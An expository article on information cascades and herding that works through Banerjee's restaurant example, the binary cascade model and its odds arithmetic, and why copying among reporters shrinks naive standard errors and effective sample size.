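# Herding and Information Cascades: Why Agreement Among People Who Copy Carries Little Information

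## What can be learned from other people's choices?

Social learning means revising one's beliefs based on what other people do, how it turns out for them, or what they say about it. It usually helps, since other people often know something useful. But it also makes people act alike, so a long run of identical choices can be based on the evidence of only one or two people. In the extreme case, which economists call an information cascade, each newcomer does best to follow the earlier choices, whatever their own evidence suggests. The theory of cascades explains how this happens among sensible people who only want the right answer. Statistics addresses how far to trust agreement among people who may have copied one another.

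### Two restaurants

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates the problem with two neighboring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people must each pick one, and all of them initially give A a 51% chance of being the better restaurant. Each person also has one piece of private evidence, which may be wrong, and everyone's evidence is equally reliable. People arrive one at a time and can see where everyone before them went, but not why.

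Suppose the evidence of 99 people favours B, but the one person whose evidence favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person can infer that the first person's evidence favoured A. Her own evidence favours B, so the two pieces cancel, and she goes to A because everyone started with a 51% chance that A is better. She would also have gone to A if her evidence had favoured it, so the third person learns nothing from her choice. The third person therefore faces the same problem as the second and also goes to A, as does everyone after. All 100 end up at A, although anyone who could pool their evidence would be practically certain that B is better.

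The outcome does not depend on the 99-to-1 split. Everyone will eat at A whenever the first person's evidence wrongly favors A. If each person's evidence is right 70% of the time, this will happen in 30% of the cases where B is better.

Nobody in the queue has made a mistake. If the second person had followed her own evidence, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after. But only the people behind her would have benefited. This is an information externality, meaning that one person's choice affects what later people can learn, and the chooser does not take that effect into account. Banerjee showed that people who did not yet know their places in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

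People can copy others even when the stakes are high. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, cites research on patients waiting for a transplant who refuse good kidneys because patients ahead in the queue refused them.

The theory dates from 1992. Banerjee took the restaurant example from an anonymous referee and built his formal model around a different problem, in which people search a continuous range of options for the only one that yields a return. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently modelled people who decide in turn whether to adopt or reject a behaviour. Their paper, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, gave cascades their name.

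### What an outsider can infer

In both models, the *state* is the unknown fact that everyone is trying to match, here which restaurant is better. A *private signal* is evidence about the state that only one person sees. An *action* is a choice that later people can observe, though they can't see the signal behind it. The *social belief* is the probability that an outsider would assign to the state after seeing only the actions so far. People could also explain their reasons to one another, but the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues concentrates on actions, partly because they may be more credible than words.

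Bayes' rule governs how a signal should move a belief. In its handiest form it works on odds:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{probability of the signal if B is better}}{\text{probability of the signal if A is better}}$$

Suppose for now that the two restaurants start at odds of 1 to 1 and that each signal is right 70% of the time. A signal favouring B then appears with probability 0.7 if B is better and 0.3 if A is better, so one such signal moves the odds in favour of B to 7 to 3, a probability of 70%. A second, independent signal for B multiplies the odds by 7 to 3 again, giving 49 to 9, or about 84%. If the second signal favours A instead, the odds become 21 to 21, which is even again. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) point out in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* that when signals are equally reliable, only the difference between the numbers on each side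 matters, so twelve for and ten against are worth the same as two for and none against.

By the same arithmetic, an outsider learns little from seeing the restaurant full. The first diner's choice reveals her signal, so the outsider multiplies the starting odds for A, 51 to 49, by 7 to 3 and gets 17 to 7, a probability of about 71%. The second diner would have chosen A whatever her signal, and so would everyone after her, so the social belief in A is still about 71% with 100 people inside. Someone who had seen all 100 signals would count 98 more for B than for A and put the odds on B above 10³⁶ to 1.

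### Independence and the margin of error

The odds rose from 7 to 3 for one signal to 49 to 9 for two because we assumed the signals were independent. This means that someone who already knew the state could learn nothing about one signal from the other. (Someone who doesn't know the state does learn something, because both signals tend to point towards the truth.) Two independent signals are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which gives odds of 49 to 9 when they agree. If the second person instead copies the first, they always agree, and they are both right 70% of the time and both wrong 30% of the time. Their agreement therefore gives odds of 7 to 3, the same as the first person's word alone.

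Independence matters in the same way when people report numbers. Suppose 100 people estimate how many seats a concert hall has. Their estimates average 1,900 and typically lie about 300 seats from that average. The *sample variance* measures this spread as the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean (statisticians divide by one less than the number of estimates, a small correction). Its square root is the standard deviation, here 300.

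If the errors are independent, some people guess too high where others guess too low, and much of the error cancels. A hundred errors of about 300 seats, all in the same direction, would add up to 30,000. Independent ones add up to only about 3,000, because it is their variances that add, and the square root of 100 is 10. Dividing by 100 people leaves a typical error in the average of 30 seats. This is the *standard error*:

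$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\sqrt{\text{number of reports}}}$$

A *95% confidence interval* runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, here from about 1,841 to 1,959. The 95% describes the method. If one repeated the exercise many times with new people, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true number.

That promise holds only if the errors are independent and have no shared bias, since averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. The formula also has a less obvious weakness. Nobody computing it knows the true number of seats, so they use the sample variance, which measures how far the reports are from one another, as a substitute for how far they are from the truth. When people adjust their estimates towards those they have already heard, the reports move closer together and the computed margin of error shrinks, whether or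 not the average has come any closer to the truth.

The restaurant is an extreme case. If an analyst counts the 100 diners at A as 100 independent opinions, the sample variance is zero, and so is the naive standard error, which is computed as if the reports were independent. The textbook interval is known to fail for unanimous samples, but the Wilson interval, which handles one-sided counts well, is also wrong here. It would put the share of people whose own evidence favours A between 96% and 100%, when the true share is 1%.

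### Cascades and herds

A person is in an *information cascade* when their best action is the same whatever their private signal. A *herd* forms when everyone from some point on takes the same action, whether or not they ignore their signals. We can identify a herd from what people did, but to identify a cascade we have to know what they would have done with different signals. The second diner would go to A with either signal, so she is in a cascade, and would be even if she were the last customer of the evening.

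The difference between a herd and a cascade is easiest to see when evidence varies in strength. Suppose most diners have only a hunch, but occasionally one arrives who has worked in both kitchens and knows which is better. No diner is then in a cascade, since anyone might have held evidence strong enough to send her to B. If no such diner happens to come, everybody still goes to A, which is a herd without a cascade. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, proved that herds must form in their analysis even though cascades might never arise.

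An observer learns nothing from each further diner in a cascade, but learns a little in a herd without one, because a diner who chooses A shows at least that she did not have overwhelming evidence for B. Choices alone often don't show which of the two is happening, so Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, had their subjects reveal their beliefs as well. Economists also use the terms differently. Banerjee's "herd behavior" means essentially what others call a cascade, and "herding" has several further meanings in economics, as Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey.

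### Other reasons for doing the same thing

People may fill one restaurant and leave its neighbour empty without learning anything from each other. Becker (1991), in *A Note on Restaurant Pricing and Other Examples of Social Influences*, assumed that a typical customer wants a place more when other customers want it, which makes the crowd part of what the diner is buying. Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Network Effects*, use the plainer case of the fax machine, whose value to a buyer depends on how many other people own one. Telling a diner for certain that the food is better at the empty restaurant would separate this motive from copying to learn. Someone who was following the crowd for information would leave, while someone who came for the crowd might well stay.

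Reputation can also produce imitation. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled managers who mimic other managers' investments and ignore substantive information of their own because they worry about how the labour market will judge them. Banerjee's diners have no such worry, and each eats the meal she chose. His result is interesting partly because it shows that people can waste information even when they bear the full consequences of their own choices. People can also imitate others because they like to conform or because those who deviate are punished.

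Herding that comes from these motives is harder to break than herding that comes from learning. Bikhchandani and colleagues argued in 1992 that sanctions, a taste for conformity and payoffs that depend on others all produce a rigid uniformity that grows more robust the longer it lasts, whereas a cascade does not. Suppose that after 100 people have gone to A, a newspaper prints a review that favours B and is exactly as reliable as one diner's signal. The social belief in A falls from odds of 17 to 7 to the original 51 to 49, and the next diner follows her own evidence. In Becker's restaurant, the review would also have to outweigh the appeal of the 100 people already inside.

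The last cause involves no influence between people. If all the diners read the same guidebook, they will choose the same restaurant without looking to see who is inside. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding" and give the example of investors all selling shares when interest rates rise. On their definition, an investor herds only if seeing what others did changes what she would otherwise have done. The distinction matters for judging efficiency, because it can be sensible for everyone to respond to the same news in the same way. It matters much less for the margin of error, because a hundred people repeating one guidebook are no more independent than a hundred people copying the first diner.

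In practice, it is hard to tell whether investors are copying each other or reacting separately to the same information. Bikhchandani and Sharma concede that it may be impossible with market data, because so many things can affect a decision to invest. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015), empirical work on financial markets had until then looked for clusters of similar trades and interpreted them as herd behaviour, although a common reaction to public announcements could have produced them.

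## How does a cascade start, and why does information stop accumulating?

Unlike market data, a model can exclude every cause of agreement except learning from others. Bikhchandani and colleagues organise their survey around what they call the simple binary model, a simplified version of their 1992 model. Its two states, "A is better" and "B is better", start out equally likely. Each person receives one signal, which is right with probability $p > 1/2$, and the signals are independent given the state. People choose A or B in a fixed order, see every earlier choice and want only to pick the better option. A person whose evidence is evenly balanced follows her own signal.

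In Banerjee's restaurant example, the starting odds favoured A by 51% to 49%, which settled ties, so one choice could start a cascade. With even starting odds and this tie rule, starting a cascade takes two choices.

### From the first person to the fourth

Let $p$ be 0.7 again. The first person has only her signal, so she follows it, and everyone after her can infer it from her choice. If the second person's signal agrees with that choice, she makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel, and under the tie rule she follows her own. Either way her choice matches her signal, so the third person can work out both signals.

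Suppose the first two people both chose A. The odds on A are then 49 to 9 before the third person consults her own signal. A signal for A would raise those odds, and a signal for B would cut them to 7 to 3, which still makes A more likely to be right. She therefore chooses A whatever her signal, and nobody can infer the signal from her choice. The fourth person knows this, so she and everyone after her face the same decision as the third person, each with odds of 49 to 9 and one signal of their own.

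If the first two people chose differently, their signals cancel, so the third person is in the first person's position and the fourth is in the second's.

Whether the next person uses her own signal therefore depends only on the lead, meaning how many more people have chosen one option than the other. She follows her signal if the lead is zero or one and ignores it if the lead is two. *Social Learning of Ranking* (Haddadan and Gao, 2026) explains why a longer lead changes nothing. A person who sees a lead of three or more can tell that the latest choices were copies, and when she discards them, a lead of two remains.

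### How soon it happens, and how often the crowd is right

The calculations are easiest if we take people in pairs. Until a cascade starts, both members of a pair act on their own signals. They disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, or 0.42, which returns everyone to even odds. They agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, or 0.58, and the next person is in a cascade. Hence

$$\text{chance of no cascade after } 2k \text{ people} = \big(2p(1-p)\big)^k$$

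If each person's private signal is correct with probability $p = 0.7$, the chance that no cascade has started is 42% after two people, about 18% after four and 1.3% after ten. Weaker signals don't delay a cascade much. Two people's signals differ at most half the time, so after 20 people the chance is below 0.1% for any $p$.

Each pair has a 0.58 chance of being the last to use its signals, so the average number of pairs is 1/0.58, and

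$$\text{average number who act on their own signal} = \frac{2}{p^2+(1-p)^2} \approx 3.4$$

On average, fewer than four people choose before a cascade starts, however weak their signals are. The signals of everyone after that have no effect, whether the queue holds a hundred people or a million.

The pair that starts the cascade is either right twice, with probability $p^2$, or wrong twice, with probability $(1-p)^2$. All earlier pairs cancelled. So

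$$\text{chance that the cascade is right} = \frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2} = \frac{0.49}{0.58} \approx 84.5\%$$

Haddadan and Gao reach the same formula by treating the lead as a random walk. It moves one step towards the truth with probability $p$ and one step away otherwise, and it stops at plus or minus two. This is the gambler's ruin problem.

A person late in the queue is therefore right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70% on her own. She would do better still if she could see other people's signals as well as their choices, and sided with the majority of the signals. A majority of 11 signals is right about 92% of the time, and a majority of 101 is almost never wrong. The cascade uses only 3.4 signals on average but is slightly more accurate than a majority of five (83.7%), because people keep consulting their signals for as long as the evidence is close. After that they ignore their signals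 permanently, so accuracy stops improving however many people join the queue.

| Each signal is right | Average number who use their own signal | Cascade is right | Majority of 11 signals is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 4.0 | 52% | 53% |
| 60% | 3.8 | 69% | 75% |
| 70% | 3.4 | 84.5% | 92% |
| 80% | 2.9 | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 2.4 | 98.8% | 99.97% |

The loss of information is greatest in the top row. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when signals are very weak, seeing what others did hardly helps. In this row it raises accuracy from 51% to 52%, while the majority of 10,001 such signals would be right about 98% of the time.

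These figures depend on the tie rule, and the one used here favours the group. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) have people toss a coin when the evidence is even, and the cascade is then right only about 75% of the time at $p = 0.7$. Later people can't tell whether a second person who agreed with the first had a matching signal or tossed a coin. *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2025) settles every tie in favour of the same action, so one choice can be enough to start a cascade, as it was with the restaurants. With signals that are right 75% of the time, the cascade is wrong with probability 4/13 in one state and 1/13 in the other. That averages 19%, against 10% when people break ties by following their own signals.

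Different starting probabilities would change the numbers too, but because there are only two states, a wrong cascade would remain possible as long as neither was ruled out. Chen (2026) proved in *Herding with Multiple States* that with three or more states, the starting probabilities can determine whether a group learns the right action or may herd on a wrong one.

### Ten choices that look like ten signals

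Suppose an outsider sees that ten people have chosen A and nobody has chosen B. If she treats the choices as ten independent signals, she multiplies even odds by 7/3 ten times and gets about 4,800 to 1. Only the first two choices revealed signals, so the true odds are still 49 to 9, or about 5.4 to 1. She will be wrong in about one such case in six, though she expects to be wrong in only about one in 4,800.

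An outsider who treats each choice as independent evidence becomes more wrong as the cascade grows, because each additional person multiplies her estimated odds by 7/3 but leaves the true odds unchanged. A dissenter in the record doesn't help much. If the tally is nine to one, the dissenter must have been first or second in line, since nobody dissents once a cascade has begun. The outsider subtracts one side from the other, gets a lead of eight, and estimates odds of nearly 900 to 1, when the true odds are still 5.4 to 1.

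### The Two-Signal Principle

In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues state the Two-Signal Principle, a more general version of this model's two-signal limit. Under suitable conditions, an observer never learns more from people's choices than from two signals of the strongest possible kind that point the same way.

Suppose the odds start even and signals can be equally strong in either direction. Let $\lambda$ be the factor by which the strongest possible signal multiplies the odds, which is 7/3 in the binary model. If the social odds on A are above $\lambda$, even the strongest signal for B leaves A ahead. The next person then chooses A whatever she has seen, so her choice doesn't change the odds. A choice can therefore be informative only while the odds are at $\lambda$ or below. That choice can't be better evidence than the strongest signal that might have prompted it, so it multiplies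 the odds by at most $\lambda$, and the odds can never exceed $\lambda^2$.

The binary model reaches this limit exactly, since 49 to 9 is 7/3 squared. If the strongest possible signal were right 90% of the time, the limit would be 81 to 1, no matter how many choices an observer saw. Her odds could stop well short of that, because a cascade can start on weaker evidence. The limit disappears only if signals can be arbitrarily strong.

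### What it would cost to learn more

The third person who copies makes the best choice for herself. Judged before anyone has chosen, her chance of being right is 78.4%, compared with 70% if she relied only on her own signal. But when she copies, the people after her can't learn her signal from her choice. The binary model lets us measure this information externality.

Suppose the first 11 people could not see one another's choices, and everyone after them could see all 11. The first two would be just as accurate as before, since they follow their own signals anyway. The other nine would each be right 70% of the time, instead of between 78% and 84% of the time if they could copy. Together, those nine would make about 1.1 fewer correct choices on average. Everyone later would be right at least 92% of the time, compared with at most 84.5% without the arrangement. Within 15 more people, the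 expected gain in correct choices would exceed the loss among those nine.

Bikhchandani and colleagues call people who have to choose without seeing earlier choices "sacrificial lambs". They add that overconfidence can also make people's choices reveal their own signals. If the first ten people overrate their signals enough to act on them whatever others chose before them, their choices reveal ten signals to everyone else.

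### The same signals in a different order

If the first four signals are A, A, B, B, everyone chooses A, but if the same signals arrive in the order B, B, A, A, everyone chooses B. People who could see all four signals would be undecided in both cases. Economists call this effect of order path dependence.

The order in which signals arrive can lead a group to choose against a clear majority of them. Suppose that six of ten signals favour B and four favour A. They can arrive in 210 different orders, and in 44 of these, about one in five, the whole queue ends up at A. Banerjee concluded that the same group facing the same problem several times would behave very differently from one time to the next. An observer looking back could easily mistake the result of any one run for more than luck. Bikhchandani and colleagues warned in 1992 that looking for grand causes can be futile when mass behaviour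 grows out of chance early events.

Who goes first also matters. Suppose one person's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time. If she goes first, the second person copies her even when his own signal points the other way, and so does everyone after him. The whole queue is then right 71% of the time, compared with 84.5% if her signal were only as accurate as the others'. If she goes second, the first two choices still reveal two signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from least to most senior, and that some courts, such as those of the US Navy, still use similar orders.

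A public announcement that is right 71% of the time does the same damage if it comes before anyone has chosen, because then even the first person follows it. The 1992 paper gave the example of early, sketchy news about the health benefits of oat bran and fish oil, which it suggested might do more harm than good by setting off fads. Conclusive news would help everyone.

### Why a long cascade can still break

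After a cascade has started, only public news can add information, because people's choices no longer supply any. The news doesn't need to be strong. In the restaurant example, one newspaper review no more reliable than a diner's own signal was enough to make the next diner use her evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade fragile if a public signal of that quality could have this effect. Every cascade in the binary model is fragile, since one public signal for B cuts the odds on A from 49:9 to 7:3.

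The news makes the next few people's own signals count again, though it does not reverse the cascade by itself. At $p = 0.7$, the news contradicts a wrong crowd 70% of the time, and the cascade that follows is then right 59% of the time. The news therefore corrects about 41% of wrong cascades. It overturns only about 1.4% of right ones, because it contradicts them 30% of the time, and even then people's own signals usually lead them back. Overall accuracy rises from 84.5% to almost 90%.

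In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how repeated public news changes the chance of a correct cascade. They assumed that people flip a coin when indifferent and that signals are right 75% of the time. Without news, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. This rises to 0.86 with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and to 0.98 with ten.

How reliable the news must be to break the cascade depends on the tie rule. If people follow their own signals when the evidence is even, the news must be at least as reliable as one private signal. If they flip a coin instead, the first two choices are weaker evidence, and at $p = 0.7$ news that is right only 57% of the time is enough.

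Correct cascades can also be fragile, and Cheredina and Lukyanov describe how people can lose one. In their model, anyone may pay for a public test that sometimes proves one of the two states, and she earns a bounty if it does. A person whose favourable signal would have started a correct cascade may run the test instead. If it fails, the failure is mild evidence against the provable state, and later people may abandon the right action. In their main example, the chance of a wrong cascade in the provable state rises from 1/13 (about 8%) to about 14%. In the other state it falls from 4/13 to zero, so the group gains on balance.

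People may also leave a cascade because they suspect that the facts have changed. In another example from the 1992 paper, there is a 5% chance that the better option switches after the hundredth person. If signals are right 90% of the time, the probability that the crowd's behaviour changes is over 9%, nearly twice as high. The paper offers this as an explanation of fads. The result is fragile because it assumes that people flip a coin when the evidence is tied. If they followed their own signals instead, the odds behind the cascade would start at 81 to 1, and the chance of a switch would have to be about 9% before anyone left the cascade.

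Their real cases are more suggestive than conclusive. Among 84 growers in a New Mexico village, the share planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, because it yielded three times as much. Two years later the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers thought the corn tasted worse. The reversal was fast, but the growers could taste the corn for themselves, so they had much better evidence than one modest public signal.

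### Banerjee's version

Banerjee's formal model produces cascades from different assumptions. It can be pictured as a mile of beach with a chest buried at one exact spot, where people take turns choosing where to dig. Anyone who picks that spot wins a fixed prize, however many others pick it too, and everyone else gets nothing. A fraction $\alpha$ of people have a tip, which is right with probability $\beta$ and otherwise points to a random spot; the rest have no tip. Each person sees where earlier people chose to dig, but not whether those people had tips, and nobody learns who was right until everyone has chosen.

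Someone without a tip copies an earlier choice, unless nobody before her had a tip either. In that case she digs at the end of the beach, which everyone recognises as a sign of having no tip. Someone with a tip who sees one person at a different spot has no reason to prefer either spot, and Banerjee assumes that she follows her own tip. Once two people have chosen the same spot, she joins them, because the first must have had a tip as good as hers, and the second is more likely to have joined if that tip was right.

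The only exception is a person whose own tip matches a spot someone has already chosen. Two wrong tips never point to the same spot on a continuous line, so a matching spot must be right.

The search fails for good if the first tip is wrong and somebody without a tip comes along and copies before anyone with a correct tip has chosen. The probability of this is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}{1-\alpha(1-\beta)}$$

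If half the people have tips and half the tips are right, about 250,000 people in a population of a million would have the correct location. Yet a third of the time, nobody would dig there. If people couldn't see each other's choices, about a quarter of them would find the chest. Watching others still helps the typical latecomer, who is right two times in three, but it creates a risk that nobody finds the chest. A large group searching independently would face almost no such risk.

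In the binary model, a choice between two options is too coarse to reveal a person's signal once the odds are lopsided. Banerjee's diggers have unlimited options but still herd. Bikhchandani and colleagues attribute this to the all-or-nothing prize. A near miss is worth nothing, so nobody digs slightly to one side of the crowd to allow for her own tip. Banerjee contrasts this with people who estimate a number and are penalized according to the size of their error. Each then reports her best estimate, later people can work out the evidence behind it, and the estimates converge on the truth.

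Hiding early choices works especially well in the beach example. If the first 20 people can't see each other's choices, two of them will choose the same spot only if both are right, so everyone after them will know that a spot chosen twice is correct. With the same tips as before, there is a 97.6% probability that at least two of the 20 have the correct location.

Banerjee also considered paying the first person to find the right spot more than those who follow, as tends to happen in academia. It may then take a larger crowd to make people with tips ignore them and follow, but a big enough crowd still does. If the first prize is only a little larger than the others, a crowd of two is enough.

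## Why does the margin of error shrink when people copy?

To get a standard error, an analyst divides the spread of the reports by the square root of their number. When people copy, they share errors that don't cancel, so the division overstates how much averaging helps. Copying also draws the reports together, which makes the spread too small. Both mistakes make the margin of error too narrow, and their effects multiply.

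### What the spread leaves out

Suppose $n$ people estimate the number of seats in a concert hall. Each estimate is right on average, and its error has variance $\sigma^2$. The correlation between two people's errors, averaged over all pairs, is $\rho$. It equals the average product of the two errors divided by $\sigma^2$, so it is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical.

The variance of the sum of the errors has $n$ terms of size $\sigma^2$, one for each person, and $n(n-1)$ terms of size $\rho\sigma^2$, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

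$$\text{true variance of the mean} = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2\,(1+(n-1)\rho)}{n}$$

The sample variance follows from an identity that holds for any set of numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with mean $\bar{x}$:

$$\sum_i (x_i - \text{truth})^2 = \sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 + n(\bar{x} - \text{truth})^2$$

On average, the left side equals $n\sigma^2$ and the last term equals $\sigma^2(1+(n-1)\rho)$. That leaves $(n-1)\sigma^2(1-\rho)$ for the middle term, which the analyst divides by $n-1$:

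$$\text{expected sample variance} = \sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

If all pairs of errors are equally and positively correlated, we can think of each error as the sum of a part that everyone shares, with variance $\rho\sigma^2$, and a private part, with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Averaging cancels most of the private error but none of the shared error. The shared part moves all the reports by the same amount, so the differences between reports reflect only the private parts. The sample variance is computed from those differences, so it does not include the shared error that remains in the average.

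The formulas don't require every pair to be equally correlated. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, proved that the formula for the mean holds exactly when variances and correlations are unequal, if $\sigma^2$ is the average variance and $\rho$ is the average covariance divided by $\sigma^2$.

### Effective sample size

The survey statistician Leslie Kish coined the term *design effect* in his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*. It is the true variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if the same number of people had been sampled independently. Here it equals $1+(n-1)\rho$. Dividing the number of reports by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*:

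$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Kish wrote about surveys that interview people in clusters. If a survey takes two people from each household and their answers have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1.5, and 1,000 interviews give the same precision as about 667 independent ones. Since the households are independent, the surveyor can estimate the correlation by comparing differences within households with differences between them. When everyone may have heard everyone else, the whole sample is a single cluster, so the surveyor has no other clusters to compare it with and can't estimate the correlation this way.

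If 100 reports have an average correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 50.5 and the effective sample size is about 2. An analyst who knew $\sigma$ but assumed independence would understate the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{50.5}$, or about 7. One who also estimated $\sigma$ from the spread of the reports would understate it by another factor of $\sqrt{2}$, making the naive standard error about ten times too small. The "95%" interval would extend about 0.195 true standard errors on either side of the mean. If the errors are normally distributed, that interval contains the true value about 15% of the time.

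| Average correlation among 100 reports | Effective sample size | Naive standard error is too small by a factor of | "95%" interval covers the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 1.4 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 3.5 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 10 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 30 | 5% |

A correlation of 0.01 is too small to see in a plot of two people's errors, but it halves the effective size of a sample of 100 reports. The proportional reduction is greater in larger samples. With 1,000 reports, the effective size is 91, and a 95% interval calculated as if the reports were independent contains the true value only 44% of the time.

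For a fixed positive correlation $\rho$, the effective sample size cannot exceed $1/\rho$, however many people report. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such upper bounds "remarkably low". With a correlation of 0.5, two experts are worth 1.33 independent ones, ten are worth 1.82, and no number of them is worth more than two. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, wrote that one more correlated expert adds "usually very little".

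### How correlated are real forecasters?

Diebold and his coauthors estimated these correlations for the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has had about 40 participants since 1990. For forecasts one to four quarters ahead, the correlation between two forecasters' errors was 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. By the formula above, 40 such forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones on growth and 1.5 to 1.7 on inflation. Averaging five growth forecasts for the next quarter reduced the mean squared error by 16% compared with a single forecast, and averaging fifteen reduced it by 18.5%.

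These correlations don't show that the forecasters copied one another. Diebold and colleagues attribute correlated errors to overlapping information, and a recession that nobody foresaw would push every forecaster's error in the same direction. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models experts who never talk to each other. Each expert's opinion is a weighted average of the same cues, such as medical tests or past sales, plus some random error. The opinions correlate more strongly when the cues correlate with one another, when the experts weight them similarly, and when the random errors are smaller. Two experts who use the same weights and make no random errors will give identical answers.

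Many published correlations between experts are between their forecasts, not their errors, so they need careful interpretation. In an example Broomell and Budescu describe, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell each year, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. If their errors were that correlated, the thirteen would be worth only 1.6 independent forecasters. But forecasts that follow the same rises and falls in sales will correlate even if their errors are independent, so the group may have been worth more.

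### Two ways of copying

To see how copying produces the correlation assumed so far, suppose that people report in turn. Each has a private signal that is right on average, with an independent error of variance $\sigma^2$. The first person reports her signal. After that, people might copy in either of two ways.

Under *outright copying*, each person repeats a randomly chosen earlier report with probability $w$, and otherwise reports her own signal. A diner who names the restaurant a friend mentioned is copying outright. Under *shading*, each person reports $w$ times the average of the earlier reports plus $1-w$ times her own signal. Someone who privately thinks the hall has 2,300 seats, hears that others say 1,900 and answers 2,000 is shading with $w = 0.75$.

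The average behaves in much the same way in both cases. Let $M_n$ be the error of the average after $n$ reports. The next person's error is $wM_n$ plus some fresh noise, $\xi_{n+1}$, that is zero on average whatever has gone before. Under shading, the noise comes only from her own signal. Under outright copying, it also includes the luck of which report she repeats. The new average has the error

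$$M_{n+1} = \frac{nM_n + wM_n + \xi_{n+1}}{n+1} = \left(1-\frac{1-w}{n+1}\right)M_n + \frac{\xi_{n+1}}{n+1}$$

Each new report therefore removes a fraction $(1-w)/(n+1)$ of the existing error and adds a little fresh noise. Over many reports, an early error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(1-w)}$, while fresh noise averages out at the usual rate, $n^{-1/2}$. The slower rate determines how quickly the average improves. If $w$ is below one half, early errors fade faster than the noise and soon stop mattering, but if $w$ is above one half, they fade more slowly and dominate the error of the average however large the sample becomes.

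### Below one half

To find the size of the error, let $T_n$ be the variance of the sum of the first $n$ errors, so that the variance of the mean is $T_n/n^2$. Under outright copying, the next report has variance $\sigma^2$ and its covariance with the existing sum is $wT_n/n$. Under shading, the next person adds $w/n$ of the existing sum, plus $1-w$ times her own error. Hence

$$\text{outright copying:}\quad T_{n+1} = \left(1+\frac{2w}{n}\right)T_n + \sigma^2$$

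$$\text{shading:}\quad T_{n+1} = \left(1+\frac{w}{n}\right)^2 T_n + (1-w)^2\sigma^2$$

For $w$ below one half, $T_n$ eventually grows in proportion to $n$. Substituting $T_n = cn$ into the equation for outright copying gives $c = 2wc + \sigma^2$, so $c = \sigma^2/(1-2w)$. For shading, the extra term $w^2T_n/n^2$ becomes negligible, which gives $c = (1-w)^2\sigma^2/(1-2w)$. In large samples, then,

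$$\text{variance of the mean} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{(1-2w)\,n} \ \text{(outright copying)}, \qquad \frac{(1-w)^2\sigma^2}{(1-2w)\,n} \ \text{(shading)}$$

The two cases look different to the analyst. Under outright copying, every report is somebody's unaltered signal, with the full variance $\sigma^2$. The expected sample variance is $n/(n-1)$ times the difference between $\sigma^2$ and the variance of the mean. In a large sample this is almost $\sigma^2$, so the reports look no closer together than independent ones. Under shading, people report numbers close to an average that barely moves, and the sample variance tends to $(1-w)^2\sigma^2$.

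In both cases, though, the naive standard error is $\sqrt{1-2w}$ times the true one. Shading makes the reports look more precise and, for $w$ below one half, makes the mean more precise than outright copying does. These two effects cancel in the ratio.

With $w = 0.2$, the "95%" interval covers the truth about 87% of the time in large samples. With $w = 0.4$, coverage drops to 62%. Under outright copying at $w = 0.4$, coverage is about 71% with 100 reports and falls toward 62% as the sample grows, even though the mean becomes more accurate.

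### At one half and above

When $w$ is one half, the variance of the mean is larger than under independence by a factor that grows with the logarithm of $n$. When $w$ is above one half, the variance falls only as $n^{-2(1-w)}$, but the naive formula still divides by $n$. The interval's coverage therefore tends to zero.

The mean still approaches the truth, but very slowly. At $w = 0.8$, halving its error takes 32 times as many reports, compared with four times as many if the reports are independent. The average from about 160,000 people who shade their reports at this rate is as accurate as the average from 100 people who report independently.

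Outright copying corresponds to a version of the *elephant random walk*, in which a walker remembers every step it has taken. At each move, the walker repeats or reverses a randomly chosen earlier step. In another version, it repeats an earlier step or takes a fresh one at random. If the steps in this second version can be any size, the walker's position is the sum of the reports under outright copying. Hu (2025), in *Berry-Esseen bounds for step-reinforced random walks*, gives the variance of this sum. In units of $\sigma^2$, it is approximately $n/(1-2w)$ when $w$ is below one half and $n\log n$ when $w$ equals one half, and it grows as $n^{2w}$ when $w$ is above one half. Hu also proved how quickly the sum approaches a normal distribution when $w$ is at most one half, which justifies using the normal distribution to calculate coverage in large samples.

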